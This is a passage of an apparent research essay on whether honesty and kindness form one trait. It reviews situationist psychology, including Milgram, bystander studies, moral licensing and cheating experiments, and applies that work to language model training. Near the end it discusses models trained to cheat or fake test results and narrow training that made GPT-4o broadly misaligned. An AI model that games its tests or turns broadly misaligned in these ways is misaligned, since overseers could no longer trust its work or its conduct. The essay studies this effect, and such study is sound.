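Research on bystanders is a firmer basis for situationism. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) reviewed many studies showing that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. The effect can be very large. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Doris's work describes an experiment in which the share of people who responded appropriately fell from 70% to 7% when two people working for the researchers did nothing.

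### Milgram's obedience studies

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers that they were taking part in research on learning. Each had to punish another person's wrong answers with electric shocks, which rose in 15-volt steps to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the victim was acting, but the protests sounded real. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter calmly insisted that the experiment had to continue.

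Doris reports that in one standard version, 65% of the volunteers went to 450 volts, and the average stopping point was 360. Milgram also described the procedure to other people and asked how far they would go themselves. Their average answer was about 150 volts, and nobody expected to go beyond 300. They thought that at most 1 or 2% of other people would reach 450 volts.

For ethical reasons, researchers can no longer run the full procedure. Jerry Burger (2009) repeated it only up to 150 volts, when the victim first demands to be let out. At that point 70% of participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. This is a good replication of the first part, but it can't show how many would have gone to 450 volts. Participants who scored high on empathic concern voiced reluctance earlier than others but were no more likely to refuse.

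Many of Milgram's volunteers objected and then carried on, so they evidently cared about the victim. Far fewer obeyed fully when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. The volunteers' compassion conflicted with their deference to authority, and they usually deferred when the experimenter was in the room.

### The argument against character

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that broad traits explain much less of people's behavior than psychologists had assumed. Correlations between a personality score and behavior, or between behavior in two situations, were mostly .20 to .30 and rarely higher. Hartshorne and May's honesty tests, which correlated at .23, were part of the evidence. If honesty in two situations correlated at .30, about 60 of every 100 people in the more honest half in the first situation would also be in the more honest half in the second.

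The effects of situations do not look overwhelming when they are also expressed as correlations. In the seminary study, the correlation between being hurried and failing to help was .37, or .42 with a graded measure of how much help each student gave. Honesty-Humility correlates at about .30 with cheating in die-roll tasks. The comparison is rough, because the correlation for hurry depends on how late the assistant made people feel and on how many students were in each group. Still, someone who thinks .30 is too low for personality to matter has little reason to see .37 as evidence that situations are powerful.

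Gilbert Harman, in a 1999 paper called *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology*, and Doris turned this research against virtue ethics, the tradition descending from Aristotle that puts good character at the center of morality. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. A virtue such as honesty or compassion is a disposition that reliably produces good conduct, even under pressure.
2. If many people had virtues, they would behave well across a wide range of situations.
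3. Experiments show that most people don't, because minor changes in circumstances alter what they do.
4. Therefore few people have virtues. At most they have "local" traits, each tied to a narrow kind of situation.

A local trait can be very narrow. Doris imagines someone who reliably helps with dropped papers after finding a dime in a phone booth, and reliably doesn't after finding none. *Lack of Character* (Doris, 2002), a longer treatment of the argument, concludes that "people typically lack character", though Doris admits that this puts it crudely. He claims only that broad virtues are much rarer than we think, not that nobody has one.

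Harman takes a more extreme position. According to the abstract of his paper on PhilArchive, there is no evidence that people have character traits in the relevant sense. He attributes the widespread belief in them to the "fundamental attribution error", the habit of crediting people's behavior to their character while overlooking their circumstances. *The indispensability of character* (2001) points out that he relies mainly on Milgram. In *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, Clarke doubts that this error pervades everyday judgments as it does some laboratory ones. Even if it did, that would show only that observers exaggerate the role of character, not that character has no role.

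Some philosophers reject or weaken the first step. They say virtue was always supposed to be rare, so we should expect most people to fail Milgram's test. Doris accepts that this is consistent, but answers that an ideal almost nobody reaches explains very little of how people behave. Others say virtue consists in noticing what matters rather than always acting on it. The seminary study is a problem for this view too, because hurry seems to have stopped some students from noticing that the man might need help.

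Some virtues may also require more consistency than others. Alfano (2013), in *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics*, distinguishes high-fidelity virtues, which require near-perfect consistency, from low-fidelity ones, which require only that a person act virtuously much more often than we would expect without the trait. Honesty is a high-fidelity virtue, so a person who passes up 70% of their chances to steal is not honest, but a person who gives to charity only now and then can still be generous. The same amount of inconsistency can therefore rule out honesty but not kindness, which could make the two look less connected than they are.

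### Why one occasion isn't enough

The third step has a more serious problem, which is that the results fit both stable and changing differences in compassion. If 100 seminarians could be ranked perfectly by compassion, the top 63 might stop for the man in the doorway when they had time to spare, and only the top 10 when they were late. Every student would keep the same rank, and the results would match the real ones. They would also match if compassion varied at random from day to day, so that different students stopped each time.

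Helzer, Furr and colleagues argue in *Agreement on the perception of moral character* that strong effects of situations are not in themselves evidence against dispositions. To find out whether some people are consistently more helpful than others, researchers have to observe the same people at least twice, which the seminary, phone-booth and Milgram experiments did not do.

Doris fairly replies that someone who helps only when they have time to spare is not compassionate in Aristotle's sense, even if everyone else helps less. So the experiments count against the belief that most people are dependably good. But they provide little evidence on the claim that honesty and concern for others form one trait, which is about how people compare with one another. Better evidence on that comes from studies that tested the same people repeatedly, such as Hartshorne and May's, which found weak but real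 consistency.

### Averages, patterns and mixed traits

Psychologists who defended traits mostly accepted that single acts are hard to predict. Seymour Epstein (1979) had people record their feelings and behavior every day for several weeks. One day usually predicted another poorly, but averages over a dozen or more days often correlated at .80 or higher. Aggregation raised the correlations here, as it did with Hartshorne and May's tests.

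Epstein's averages don't fully answer the situationists, because people spend most days in the same few places with the same few people. Doris accepts that a student who is punctual for lectures all term has a stable habit, but we can't infer from it whether the student also hands in essays on time. Mischel and Philip Peake (1982) found that college students' conscientious behavior was much more consistent over time in one kind of situation than across different kinds.

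Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later argued that the way a person's behavior varies between situations is part of their personality. With Jack Wright, they observed children at a summer camp over several weeks and recorded how each reacted to five kinds of event, including teasing by another child and a warning from an adult. Two children could be equally aggressive overall, but one might lash out when teased and the other when warned. These if-then patterns were moderately stable. On this account, a person who lies to bosses but never to friends is consistent, because both behaviors may follow from how that person sees authority.

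This partly concedes Doris's point, since if-then patterns look a lot like local traits. But Mischel and Shoda expect one pattern to cover every situation that has the same meaning for the person, however different those situations look from outside. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Doris never properly defines a "situation", so a local trait could be as narrow as honesty about financial disclosures or as broad as honesty at work. If it can be that broad, his dispute with believers in broad traits is only about degree.

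William Fleeson (2001) offered a way for both sides to be right. He had people report several times a day, for two or three weeks, how they were behaving at that moment. Most people showed nearly the full range of behavior on each Big Five trait. For example, someone might be quiet at breakfast and talkative at lunch. Yet each person's average was extremely stable from one part of the study to another. Fleeson therefore treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states. A person's trait level is the middle of that distribution, so it is much more useful for predicting their behavior over a month than on a single afternoon.

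Fleeson's result is about personality in general, and average honesty is harder to observe than average talkativeness because a person may go weeks without a serious temptation to lie. Their responses to these rare temptations could still follow a stable distribution, but estimating its average would take far longer.

The philosopher Christian Miller, in *Moral Character* (2013), accepts much of the experimental evidence but not the conclusion that traits are merely local. He thinks most people have "mixed" traits, which are not reliable enough to be virtues but too decent to be vices. A typical person wants to gain by cheating, believes that cheating is wrong, and wants to think of themselves as honest, so they cheat a little when it is safe and stop before it becomes embarrassing. Their conduct varies across situations, but their motives stay the same. This plausibly explains why some people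 lie about a die roll for a few euros but would never rob anyone. However, the explanation can fit many results after the fact, so it needs predictions about which circumstances will bring out which motive.

### Whether acquaintances agree

If people really differ in moral character, those who know them should agree about who is better. Helzer and colleagues asked 173 students and community members to rate themselves on 41 statements about fairness, honesty, compassion, temperance and morality in general. They also collected ratings of the same people from 493 friends, relatives and coworkers.

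People's overall ratings of themselves correlated at .36 with an acquaintance's rating, and two acquaintances' ratings of the same person correlated at .24. Helzer and colleagues argue that this agreement reflects something about the person that persists across settings, because different acquaintances see the person in different settings. Adjusting for how much the acquaintances liked the person made little difference, so liking explains little of the agreement.

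The agreement was weaker on the two traits that matter most here:

| Trait | Self and acquaintance | Two acquaintances |
|---|---|---|
| Overall moral character | .36 | .24 |
| Temperance | .42 | .35 |
| Compassion | .15 | .22 |
| Honesty | .20 | .09 |

A correlation of .09 means that one friend's opinion of a person's honesty barely predicts another friend's. This could be because people are more honest with some friends than with others, as situationists would expect, or because friends don't detect successful lies. Temperance is easier to judge because friends can see how much someone drinks.

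The agreement also came mostly from the community members. Their acquaintances agreed on overall character at .36, while the students' acquaintances agreed at only .08. The students had nominated parents, friends from home and friends from college, who knew them in different settings. Agreement among such raters would be the clearest evidence of a general character, and there was hardly any. Helzer and colleagues suggest that young people's characters may be less settled, or that parents rated their children charitably. Both are possible, but Doris would also have predicted this result.

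### Whether good traits come together

Virtue ethicists usually expect good traits to go together, so that a generous person is more likely to be compassionate than callous. Aristotle went further, holding that nobody could fully have one virtue without the rest, because all of them depend on practical wisdom. Doris denies even the weaker claim, arguing that personality is typically "fragmented", with good and bad dispositions in the same person. For example, an accountant who is honest at work might be cruel at home and lie to his wife.

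If he is right, we have little reason to expect callousness to accompany dishonesty. But this part of his argument has the least experimental support. None of the three famous experiments measured both honesty and concern for others, so none could show whether the two go together.

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions men who took part in the Holocaust by day and were good fathers at home, and others who were kind to prisoners they later helped to murder. Such cases prove that kindness and cruelty can exist in the same person, but not that the two are unrelated across people, just as short, heavy people don't disprove the correlation between height and weight. The same review describes a study by Samuel and Pearl Oliner of people who rescued Jews outside any organized community effort. The Oliners found a few stable types among them, including people with strong empathy for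 others in general and people with a long record of social responsibility.

Questionnaires are more informative about the correlation. In Helzer and colleagues' study, people's ratings of their own honesty and compassion correlated at .46. The honesty scale was unreliable, and correcting both scales for measurement error would raise the correlation to about .74, well above most other estimates. However, people's wish to look good could inflate this figure too. Helzer and colleagues' adjustment for liking doesn't fix that, because it concerns only agreement between different raters.

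Even if we take the correlation of .46 at face value, many people would have fragmented characters. About 35 of every 100 people in the more honest half would be in the less compassionate half. Doris is therefore right that we shouldn't confidently infer a person's kindness from their honesty, but the evidence is against the stronger claim that the two are unrelated.

### Cheating with a shredder

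Markowitz and Levine, in *It's the Situation and Your Disposition* (2021), tried to measure how situation and disposition each affect cheating in one experiment. They gave 114 students four minutes to search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to exactly 10. Each solved grid was worth 25 cents, though only one student, chosen at random, would be paid. Half of the twenty grids had no solution. Some students shredded their worksheets before reporting their scores, so nobody could check the scores, and the rest handed their worksheets in.

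The students with a shredder claimed to have solved 2.65 grids on average. Those who handed in their worksheets claimed 2.30 but had solved 1.80. Since some of them also overstated their scores, perhaps by honest mistake, the fair comparison is between the two groups' claims. That difference is only 0.35 of a grid, which could easily be chance in a sample this small.

Markowitz and Levine then reanalyzed data on 5,757 people from a multi-laboratory study that had failed to replicate a well-known finding that recalling the Ten Commandments reduces cheating. People who could cheat claimed to have solved 0.18 more grids on average than those who could not. The paper treats this as a fairly large effect of 0.61 standard deviations, but the test statistic it reports (*t* = 2.67) implies that the opportunity to cheat had only a small effect, of less than 0.1 standard deviations.

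The results for personality are harder to interpret. Students high in Honesty-Humility reported lower scores overall, as one would expect if they cheated less. But the correlation was only −.10 among students with a shredder, and −.40 with the real scores of students without one. Those real scores had been checked, so the more honest students must have solved fewer grids for some reason other than cheating less. Markowitz and Levine also found a hint that having a shredder affected the honest students more than the dishonest ones (*p* = .054). This difference disappeared when they compared the claimed scores of both groups, and in the larger sample.

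So this experiment is weak evidence for their view that the effect of personality depends on the situation. The larger die-roll studies better fit a simpler account, in which the situation provides the chance to cheat and Honesty-Humility helps determine who takes it.

Markowitz and Levine describe an experiment by Bond and colleagues (2013) in which everyone with a strong incentive to lie lied, and everyone with an incentive to be honest told the truth. When everyone in a group acts alike, no trait can correlate with what they do, however much they differ in other circumstances. A low correlation between a trait and behavior in a very tempting situation is therefore poor evidence that people have no character.

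### What a lesson in one setting should change

Suppose a clerk joins an office where managers reward staff for faking safety inspections and penalize anyone who objects. After a year, he fakes them without hesitation. The accounts above explain how people differ, not how they change, but each suggests something about how else he may have changed over that year.

If honesty is a broad trait, he should also have become more willing to lie to his friends and cheat on his taxes. If the virtues depend on one another, as Aristotle thought, he should also have come to care less about other people.

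If traits are local, he has learned to fake inspections in that office, and a new job with honest managers might be enough to stop him. Doris mentions research by the psychologist Stephen Ceci suggesting that even mathematical skill often fails to transfer from the classroom to the workplace. Doris advises people to choose their situations carefully instead of trusting their character. For example, a married person should decline a candlelit dinner with a colleague they have been flirting with. Similarly, the office should stop rewarding faked inspections, and a developer should repair the broken tests.

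Mischel and Shoda's account implies that the lesson will spread to situations that mean the same thing to the clerk. If he sees inspections as pointless paperwork that his boss wants out of the way, he may fake other paperwork and still tell his friends the truth. If he thinks inspections protect people and fakes them anyway, he is learning to ignore harm and is more likely to become less kind.

On Fleeson's account, the clerk's average honesty can fall even if his dishonesty doesn't spread to other conduct. If inspections make up a tenth of his chances to be dishonest, and he goes from never faking them to always faking them but otherwise behaves as before, his overall rate of dishonesty rises by ten percentage points. A broad measure of honesty would register that change, so researchers who want to detect spread have to leave the trained conduct out of their measure.

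If people have the mixed traits Miller describes, the outcome depends on how the clerk explains his behavior to himself. He may decide that decent people fake inspections all the time, in which case he can cheat more in similar ways and go on being kind. Or he may conclude that he isn't a decent person and lose the wish to live up to a good opinion of himself. That wish had been restraining both his lying and his cruelty.

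## Studies of whether a change in one kind of conduct spreads to others

The human studies most like training a model are those in which something changes a person's conduct and researchers then observe how else that person behaves. After a single dishonest act, people on average do slightly more good, perhaps out of guilt. Longer experiences, such as a year with a mentor or military service, can change people for years, but few studies of them measured both honesty and concern for others.

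### Building honesty in schools

In February 1928, while the Character Education Inquiry was still running, Mark May warned a conference on character in Chicago that "we cannot assume transfer of training from one situation to another". He shared Edward Thorndike's view that habits carry over only to situations that have elements in common. Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had asked people to practice estimating the areas of rectangles, and found that they improved much less on other shapes. On this theory, a pupil who learns not to copy in arithmetic may also stop copying in spelling, because the lessons share a classroom and a neighbor's paper, but he has no particular reason to start returning extra change to shopkeepers.

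William Kilpatrick, a philosopher at the same college as May, told the conference nearly the opposite. He wanted teachers to build honesty in children so that, when the time came, "the appropriate conduct will carry itself". According to Fairchild, most of the other speakers also held this conventional view, which goes back at least to Aristotle. He thought that people become just by doing just actions, as they become builders by building. Lapsley and Narvaez, in *Character Education*, point out that Aristotle meant practice guided by a virtuous tutor, which is closer to coaching a skill than to drilling a habit. A good coach would also explain to the pupil what copying and keeping the change have in common.

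The low correlations May found between honesty tests don't show whether a lesson that changes one kind of conduct would change others. If a lesson made every child a little less likely to cheat at everything, the correlations could stay as low as before.

Fairchild (2006) thought that evaluations of character education had reached only tentative conclusions. In a large American trial, the Social and Character Development Research Consortium (2010) randomly assigned 84 elementary schools either to receive one of seven programs or to continue as usual, and followed pupils from third to fifth grade. On average, the programs did not improve the pupils' behavior or their social and emotional skills. But the comparison schools often taught character in their own ways, and the trial relied on reports by children, parents and teachers rather than secret tests like the Inquiry's, so it could have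 missed a modest change in cheating.

### A year with a mentor

Abeler, Falk and Kosse (2021), in *Malleability of Preferences for Honesty*, got a more encouraging result from a program that did not teach honesty. They recruited 590 children aged about eight in Cologne and Bonn whose parents had low incomes, had less education or lived apart. They randomly chose 212 of them to get a mentor, usually a university student, who would spend an afternoon a week with the child for up to a year. The pairs cooked, played football or went to the zoo.

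About four years after the program ended, 394 of the children took an honesty test. Each child silently predicted the result of a die roll, rolled the die and reported whether the prediction was right. A "yes" earned €2.50, and nobody could check it. Abeler and colleagues estimate that 58% of the children in the control group were prepared to lie, compared with 44% of those who had been offered a mentor. Applying the equation for die-roll tasks to these estimates gives "yes" rates of about 65% in the control group and 53% in the group offered a mentor, compared with the 17% expected if every child were honest.

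With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be from about 2 to 26 percentage points. The measured difference may understate the effect of having a mentor, because about a quarter of the children in the group offered one never started the program. If the offer alone had no effect on those children, the reduction among the children who did start was about 19 points.

Kosse and colleagues reported in 2020 that the program had also made the children more prosocial. Abeler and colleagues describe the effect on honesty as distinct from the effect on prosociality, so the children did not become more honest merely by becoming kinder. This is consistent with a warm upbringing encouraging each quality separately. Honesty increased most among children whose parents were less warm or less trusting, which suggests that the mentors gave these children something they lacked at home.

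This is good evidence that experience can change honesty for years, and that one experience can improve both honesty and kindness. It is not evidence that a change in one spreads to the other, since nobody changed the children's honesty alone. Giving a child a new adult friend is also a much broader intervention than rewarding a model for faking test results.

### Whether small lies lead to bigger ones

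In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) gave people several rounds in which they could cheat for money. People cheated more when the temptation grew gradually than when it came all at once.

Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The brain adapts to dishonesty*, tested whether dishonesty escalates even when the stakes stay the same. Participants estimated how much money was in pictures of jars of pennies. Depending on the condition, inaccurate estimates could benefit or harm the participant or a partner, according to the review *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*. When lying benefited the participant, the lies grew over the experiment, while the response to lying weakened in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. The larger the drop in this response from one lie to the next, the more the following lie tended to grow. In Scientific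 American's *Liar, Liar*, Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist not involved in the study, calls the weakening response an intriguing explanation for the escalation but wants to see the result replicated in a larger sample.

When participants lied only to help someone else, the dishonesty stayed at a constant rate, according to RealKM's *The brain adapts to dishonesty [2016’s top 100 journal articles]*. If repetition simply made lying easier, lies for a partner should have grown too. The participants seem to have become used to taking more for themselves, which is closer to selfishness than to dishonesty in general. But the study did not test whether they also became less generous after the jar task.

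Other experiments have found no escalation, or the reverse. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which some participants could take part in severe corruption immediately and others first went through minor forms. Severe corruption was more likely when the opportunity came abruptly, even though the payoffs were the same. In the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, Köbis suggests that people may be reluctant to be corrupt repeatedly, especially when the decisions come in quick succession.

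*Cognitive load promotes honesty* reports an exploratory result that dishonesty tended, if anything, to decline over time. Unlike Garrett's participants, who were paid for only one randomly chosen trial, these participants were paid for every trial and may have felt after a while that they had earned enough.

Some experiments therefore do find escalation, but it depends on details such as the order of the temptations and how people are paid. All of these studies also measured only further conduct of much the same kind. Someone who tells increasingly large lies about small sums might still be just as willing to help a colleague.

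### What people do after behaving badly

In many other experiments, the later conduct can be of a different kind from the earlier conduct. Participants do something good or bad, or recall or imagine doing so, and then make a second moral choice. Researchers compare their choices with those of people who started with something neutral. In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) combined these experiments in two meta-analyses, one for good initial behavior and one for bad. They report effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations.

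| How the experiment began | What it measured next | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| A bad act | Good conduct, such as volunteering | 0.27 more good conduct |
| A bad act | Bad conduct, such as cheating | About zero |
| A good act | Bad conduct | 0.25 more bad conduct |
| Agreeing to a small request for help | Agreeing to a larger request | 0.44 more agreement |
| Any other good act | Good conduct | About zero |

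The top row matters most for the one-trait idea. People helped more after a bad act, when they should have helped less if a bad act made people worse in general. Psychologists call this moral compensation. An effect of 0.27 means that about 61 of every 100 people who had first done something bad would do more good than the average person who had not. In an early example, Carlsmith and Gross (1969) found that people who believed they had given someone painful electric shocks were more likely than others to volunteer for an environmental campaign.

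Two methods of correcting for unpublished studies reduce the estimate to 0.12 and −0.01, so the true effect is probably smaller. Ferguson and colleagues advise against treating these figures as the true size, because such corrections can go too far when studies are small and varied. But even an effect of zero would be evidence against the idea that one bad act makes people less kind.

There is much less evidence on further bad conduct. Of the 132 effects in this meta-analysis, 113 concern good conduct and 18 concern bad conduct. The average for those 18 could plausibly lie anywhere between a rise in bad conduct of 0.28 and a fall of 0.24. So the experiments can't rule out that people who misbehave once go on to misbehave more, with an increase about as large as the compensation found in the other experiments.

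These "bad acts" also varied, and in about a third of the effects, people had merely failed to do something good. Many of those effects come from studies of a sales technique in which someone first makes a request so large that people refuse, such as a long commitment to volunteer, and then makes a smaller one. Refusing such a request is a poor stand-in for lying. Ploner and Regner (2013) directly tested whether dishonesty spreads to unkindness. They induced some participants to cheat and found no effect on how generous those participants were afterwards, though this is only one experiment.

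Guilt is the obvious explanation for why people compensate for bad conduct with good. In *Conscience Accounting*, Gneezy, Imas and Madarasz (2012) gave people an ethical choice and later a chance to donate to charity. Those who had chosen unethically were more likely to donate. They were not randomly assigned to do so, and those who cheated may also have had more money to give. But they were also more likely to donate when the chance came soon after the unethical choice, which fading guilt would explain and extra money would not.

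The published version, also called *Conscience Accounting*, adds that people behaved more unethically if they knew beforehand that they could donate. Some of them seem to have planned to make up for it, and their dishonesty and generosity made each other easier within the same hour.

### When a bad act becomes a verdict on oneself

People sometimes behave worse after thinking about a bad act they committed. Cornelissen and colleagues (2013) asked participants to recall something unethical they had done. Those who thought about its concrete consequences then gave more in a dictator game and cheated less than people who had recalled something neutral. Those who thought about it in terms of abstract moral values gave less and cheated more.

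This is one of the few experiments to measure both honesty and giving, and the two rose or fell together in each condition. The proposed explanation for the second group is self-perception, the theory that people infer what they are like from what they have done. Someone who thinks they hurt another person may try to make amends, while someone who concludes that they don't care much about honesty may act accordingly. Self-perception theory resembles the idea that training teaches a language model what sort of character it is playing.

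However, the wider literature doesn't support this explanation. Ferguson and colleagues compared experiments that drew attention to people's identity with those that drew attention to the behavior itself, and found similar amounts of compensation (0.18 and 0.24). They found no conditions in which bad acts reliably led to worse conduct. Self-perception should also have a stronger effect when people do something than when they only recall or imagine it, and when the two acts are alike, but neither factor made a reliable difference.

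### Good deeds as a license

Some psychologists think that doing a good deed makes people feel free to behave badly afterward, an effect called moral licensing. In the best-known experiments, by Monin and Miller (2001), participants who had the chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were then more willing to express discriminatory attitudes in an imaginary hiring decision. Mazar and Zhong (2010) reported that people cheated more after choosing environmentally friendly products. If that result were right, acting on concern for others would make people less honest, the opposite of what the one-trait idea predicts.

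The evidence has since weakened. A multi-laboratory project replicated Monin and Miller's effect, but at 0.15 standard deviations instead of 0.87. Urban and colleagues failed to replicate the finding about green products. Blanken and colleagues failed to replicate an experiment in which people who wrote about their own good traits gave less to charity. In another study, people who recalled a good deed donated less than people who recalled a bad one. Rotella and Barclay repeated that study and found the opposite.

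Two early meta-analyses put the average licensing effect at about 0.3, but they included only studies in which the researchers had predicted licensing. They left out studies in which the researchers predicted, and found, that people would go on being good. In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, Kuper and Bott corrected the larger of the two datasets for missing studies, which lowered the estimate to −0.05 by one method and 0.18 by another.

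In a newer analysis of 115 experiments, *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) found that licensing depends on having an audience. After correcting for missing studies, the estimated effect was 0.51 when other people observed the participants and −0.01 when nobody did. This suggests that a good deed mainly reassures people about their reputation. A man whose colleagues have just seen him give to charity can be a little selfish in front of them without worrying much about what they think of him. His values need not have changed, and if nobody was watching, he apparently behaves as he would have anyway.

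Kindness does seem to lead to more kindness in one situation. People who agree to a small request for help are more likely to agree to a larger one. For example, Foss and Dempsey (1979) found that people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. This fits May's view, because both requests ask for the same sort of help. Ferguson and colleagues found no such consistency in studies where the good acts differed more in kind.

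### Excuses that protect a good opinion of oneself

Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement explains how people can do wrong repeatedly without feeling guilty. They tell themselves that everybody does it, that the boss wanted it, that nobody was really hurt or that the victim deserved it. Welsh and colleagues found that this kind of reasoning helped explain why gradual temptation led to more cheating.

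Such excuses could keep bad conduct from spreading. For example, a clerk who fakes inspections may tell himself that they are pointless and stay decent elsewhere. But someone who can excuse one thing may get better at excusing others.

Bandura and colleagues (1996) found that schoolchildren who readily used these excuses were less helpful and felt less guilt, and were also more aggressive and delinquent. Because the study compared children with one another, it doesn't show that learning to excuse cheating makes a child less kind. Cold children may find excuses easier to believe. The type of excuse probably matters too, since a child who says "nobody was hurt" still treats harm as a reason not to do something, while one who says "they deserved it" doesn't.

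### Bankers and economics students

Careers last decades, so they allow a longer test than an hour-long laboratory session. If practice in one setting changes character, people in some occupations should differ from other people in ways they didn't before they joined.

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with up to $20 at stake on each toss. Beforehand, half of them answered questions about everyday life and half about their job. Those asked about everyday life reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, and those asked about their job reported winning 58.2%. If nobody reported a winning toss as a losing one, the first group misreported about 3% of their losing tosses and the second group about 16%.

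This result suggests that thinking about work makes bankers less honest. It is often cited as evidence for the broader claim that banking makes people dishonest, which it supports less well. The bankers had spent years in the industry, yet those who weren't thinking about work were almost perfectly honest. If their jobs had taught them to lie, the habit had not spread beyond work.

The finding is also disputed. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) ran a similar experiment with 768 bankers in the Middle East and Asia-Pacific and found no significant effect. Cohn and colleagues replied that banks could decline to take part, so those that agreed may have had less to hide. Neither experiment measured concern for others.

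Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) found that economics students betrayed their partner in a prisoner's dilemma about 60% of the time, compared with 39% for other students. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The main difficulty is telling whether the lessons made the economics students more selfish or whether selfish people were more likely to choose economics.

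Frank and colleagues asked students at the start and end of a term whether they would return lost money or report a billing error in their favor. Students whose economics teacher emphasized game theory became less honest in their answers than students taking astronomy. The situations were imaginary and the students had chosen their courses, but the study did follow the same people over time.

Frey and Meier (2003) had better data on real generosity. Every term, students at the University of Zurich decided whether to give money to two funds for other students. Economics students gave less than others, but the gap existed before their studies could have affected them and did not grow, so years of learning about self-interest did not seem to reduce their giving. Perhaps economics made some students less honest in hypothetical cases without making them less generous, but the two studies covered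 different students in different countries, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Military service

Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues (2012) found both selection and change in the German army. They followed young men from their last years at school, when those who refused conscription did civilian service instead. The men who joined the army were already lower in Big Five Agreeableness. After training, they were lower than the comparison group even when the researchers allowed for the earlier difference. The gap was still there five years later, after the men had gone on to university or jobs.

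This is some of the best evidence that an intense experience can shift a broad trait, but it is less clear which experience did. Civilian service often meant caring for old or disabled people, and part of the gap may exist because that work made the men who did it more agreeable. The Agreeableness score also mixes honesty with kindness, so we can't tell from it whether the soldiers changed in one or both.

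### Whether honesty and kindness change together

A study could answer this by measuring Honesty-Humility and concern for others in the same people several times, then correlating the changes. If people who become less honest also tend to become less concerned for others, the two may affect each other or share a cause.

In comparisons between age groups, older people score higher on Honesty-Humility but not on HEXACO Agreeableness. Whatever makes people more honest as they age therefore doesn't seem to make them more patient, though it might still make them more sympathetic.

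Such a study may be hard to do because ordinary life changes people too little. *When Friends’ and Society’s Expectations Collide* followed students through four years of college. On average, their Conscientiousness rose but their Agreeableness did not change. Students also mostly kept their rank in Agreeableness, with scores at the beginning and end correlating at .70 after correction for measurement error. Some students may still have become kinder and others less kind, but the study could not reliably detect such differences. If researchers can barely measure change in one trait, they will struggle to correlate it with change in another. They would do better to study people whose lives have changed abruptly, such as recruits or the children who were offered mentors.

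### Acts that people see as permitted

Nobody expects poker players who bluff all evening to lie to their families as a result. If that intuition is right, dishonesty spreads through the belief that one has done wrong rather than through the false statement itself. This resembles Hartshorne and May's view that a child's conduct depends partly on understanding what an act implies.

Theories of self-image also predict that permitted acts spread less, because an act can't lower people's opinion of themselves if they see nothing wrong with it. But Ferguson and colleagues point out that researchers usually assume participants see a task in moral terms and rarely check. A direct test would have some people bluff in a game that allows it and others tell the same falsehoods when the rules forbid it, then measure both groups' honesty and generosity in a different setting. None of the experiments described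 here made that comparison.

Believing that a bad act is allowed could also lead people to repeat it more often. Guilt seems to be part of what stops people from getting worse after a bad act, because it leads them to make amends. Someone who believes the act is allowed has no reason to feel guilty, and so no reason to make amends or stop. A banker who thinks that misleading customers is part of the job might lie to them more often than a banker who is ashamed of it, yet be more considerate to neighbors.

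Military training is a reason not to rely too heavily on permission. Soldiers learn to be harsh on orders and with their country's approval, yet the German recruits seem to have stayed less agreeable for years after they left the military. Being told that conduct is acceptable may protect people's opinion of themselves without undoing the effects of practice. This also matters for inoculation prompting, which relies on telling a model that the unwanted conduct is allowed.

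## How honesty and kindness are linked in text and in language models

A language model learns about people from text, which contains what people believe about character as well as what they do. In one model's word associations, "sincere" and "kind" are linked much more closely than honesty and sympathy are in questionnaires. So if a model treats being trained to cheat as evidence about the character it is playing, it could lose more of its concern for others than a person would. But training only partly resembles such inference.

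### From text to the Assistant

A model that has learned to predict novels probably treats a character who has just forged a will as likely to be cold to his sister. According to Marks and colleagues, later training draws on associations like this one. In one of their examples, which has nothing to do with morality, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to give the number of US states as 38. The names and the number are connected only because someone who uses those names probably lived in the 19th century.

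They also cite work by Wang and others on OpenAI's GPT-4o after narrow training had made it behave badly in general. The pattern of internal activity that most strongly controlled the bad behavior also appeared when the model read quotes from morally questionable characters. This suggests that the training drew on a type of character the model had already learned.

### What people believe about character

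In 1920, Edward Thorndike described the halo effect. Army officers had rated their men separately on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and the ratings correlated more strongly than he thought the real qualities could. A good general impression seemed to raise every rating, and it may do the same when people rate a friend's honesty and kindness.

People also have lay theories about which traits go together. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) traces research on these theories to a 1968 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, which found that people's impressions vary mainly along two dimensions, from socially good to bad and from intellectually good to bad. Some psychologists, including Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder, argued that personality ratings mostly reflect the rater's ideas about which words have similar meanings.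 If so, some of the correlations in personality questionnaires reflect what words mean rather than how people behave. They can't all be explained this way, because Honesty-Humility scores predict who cheats when nobody can find out.

It is harder to tell whether people overestimate how closely moral traits are linked in behavior. Honesty and compassion were more closely linked in the self-ratings Helzer and colleagues collected than in the rough calculation from cheating tasks and money games. But single acts are so noisy that we would expect this difference even if people's beliefs were accurate. In a fairer test, people would guess how much die-roll cheats give away in a dictator game, and researchers would compare the guesses with what the cheats actually give. I suspect people would overestimate the link because of the halo effect.

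### Words that keep the same company

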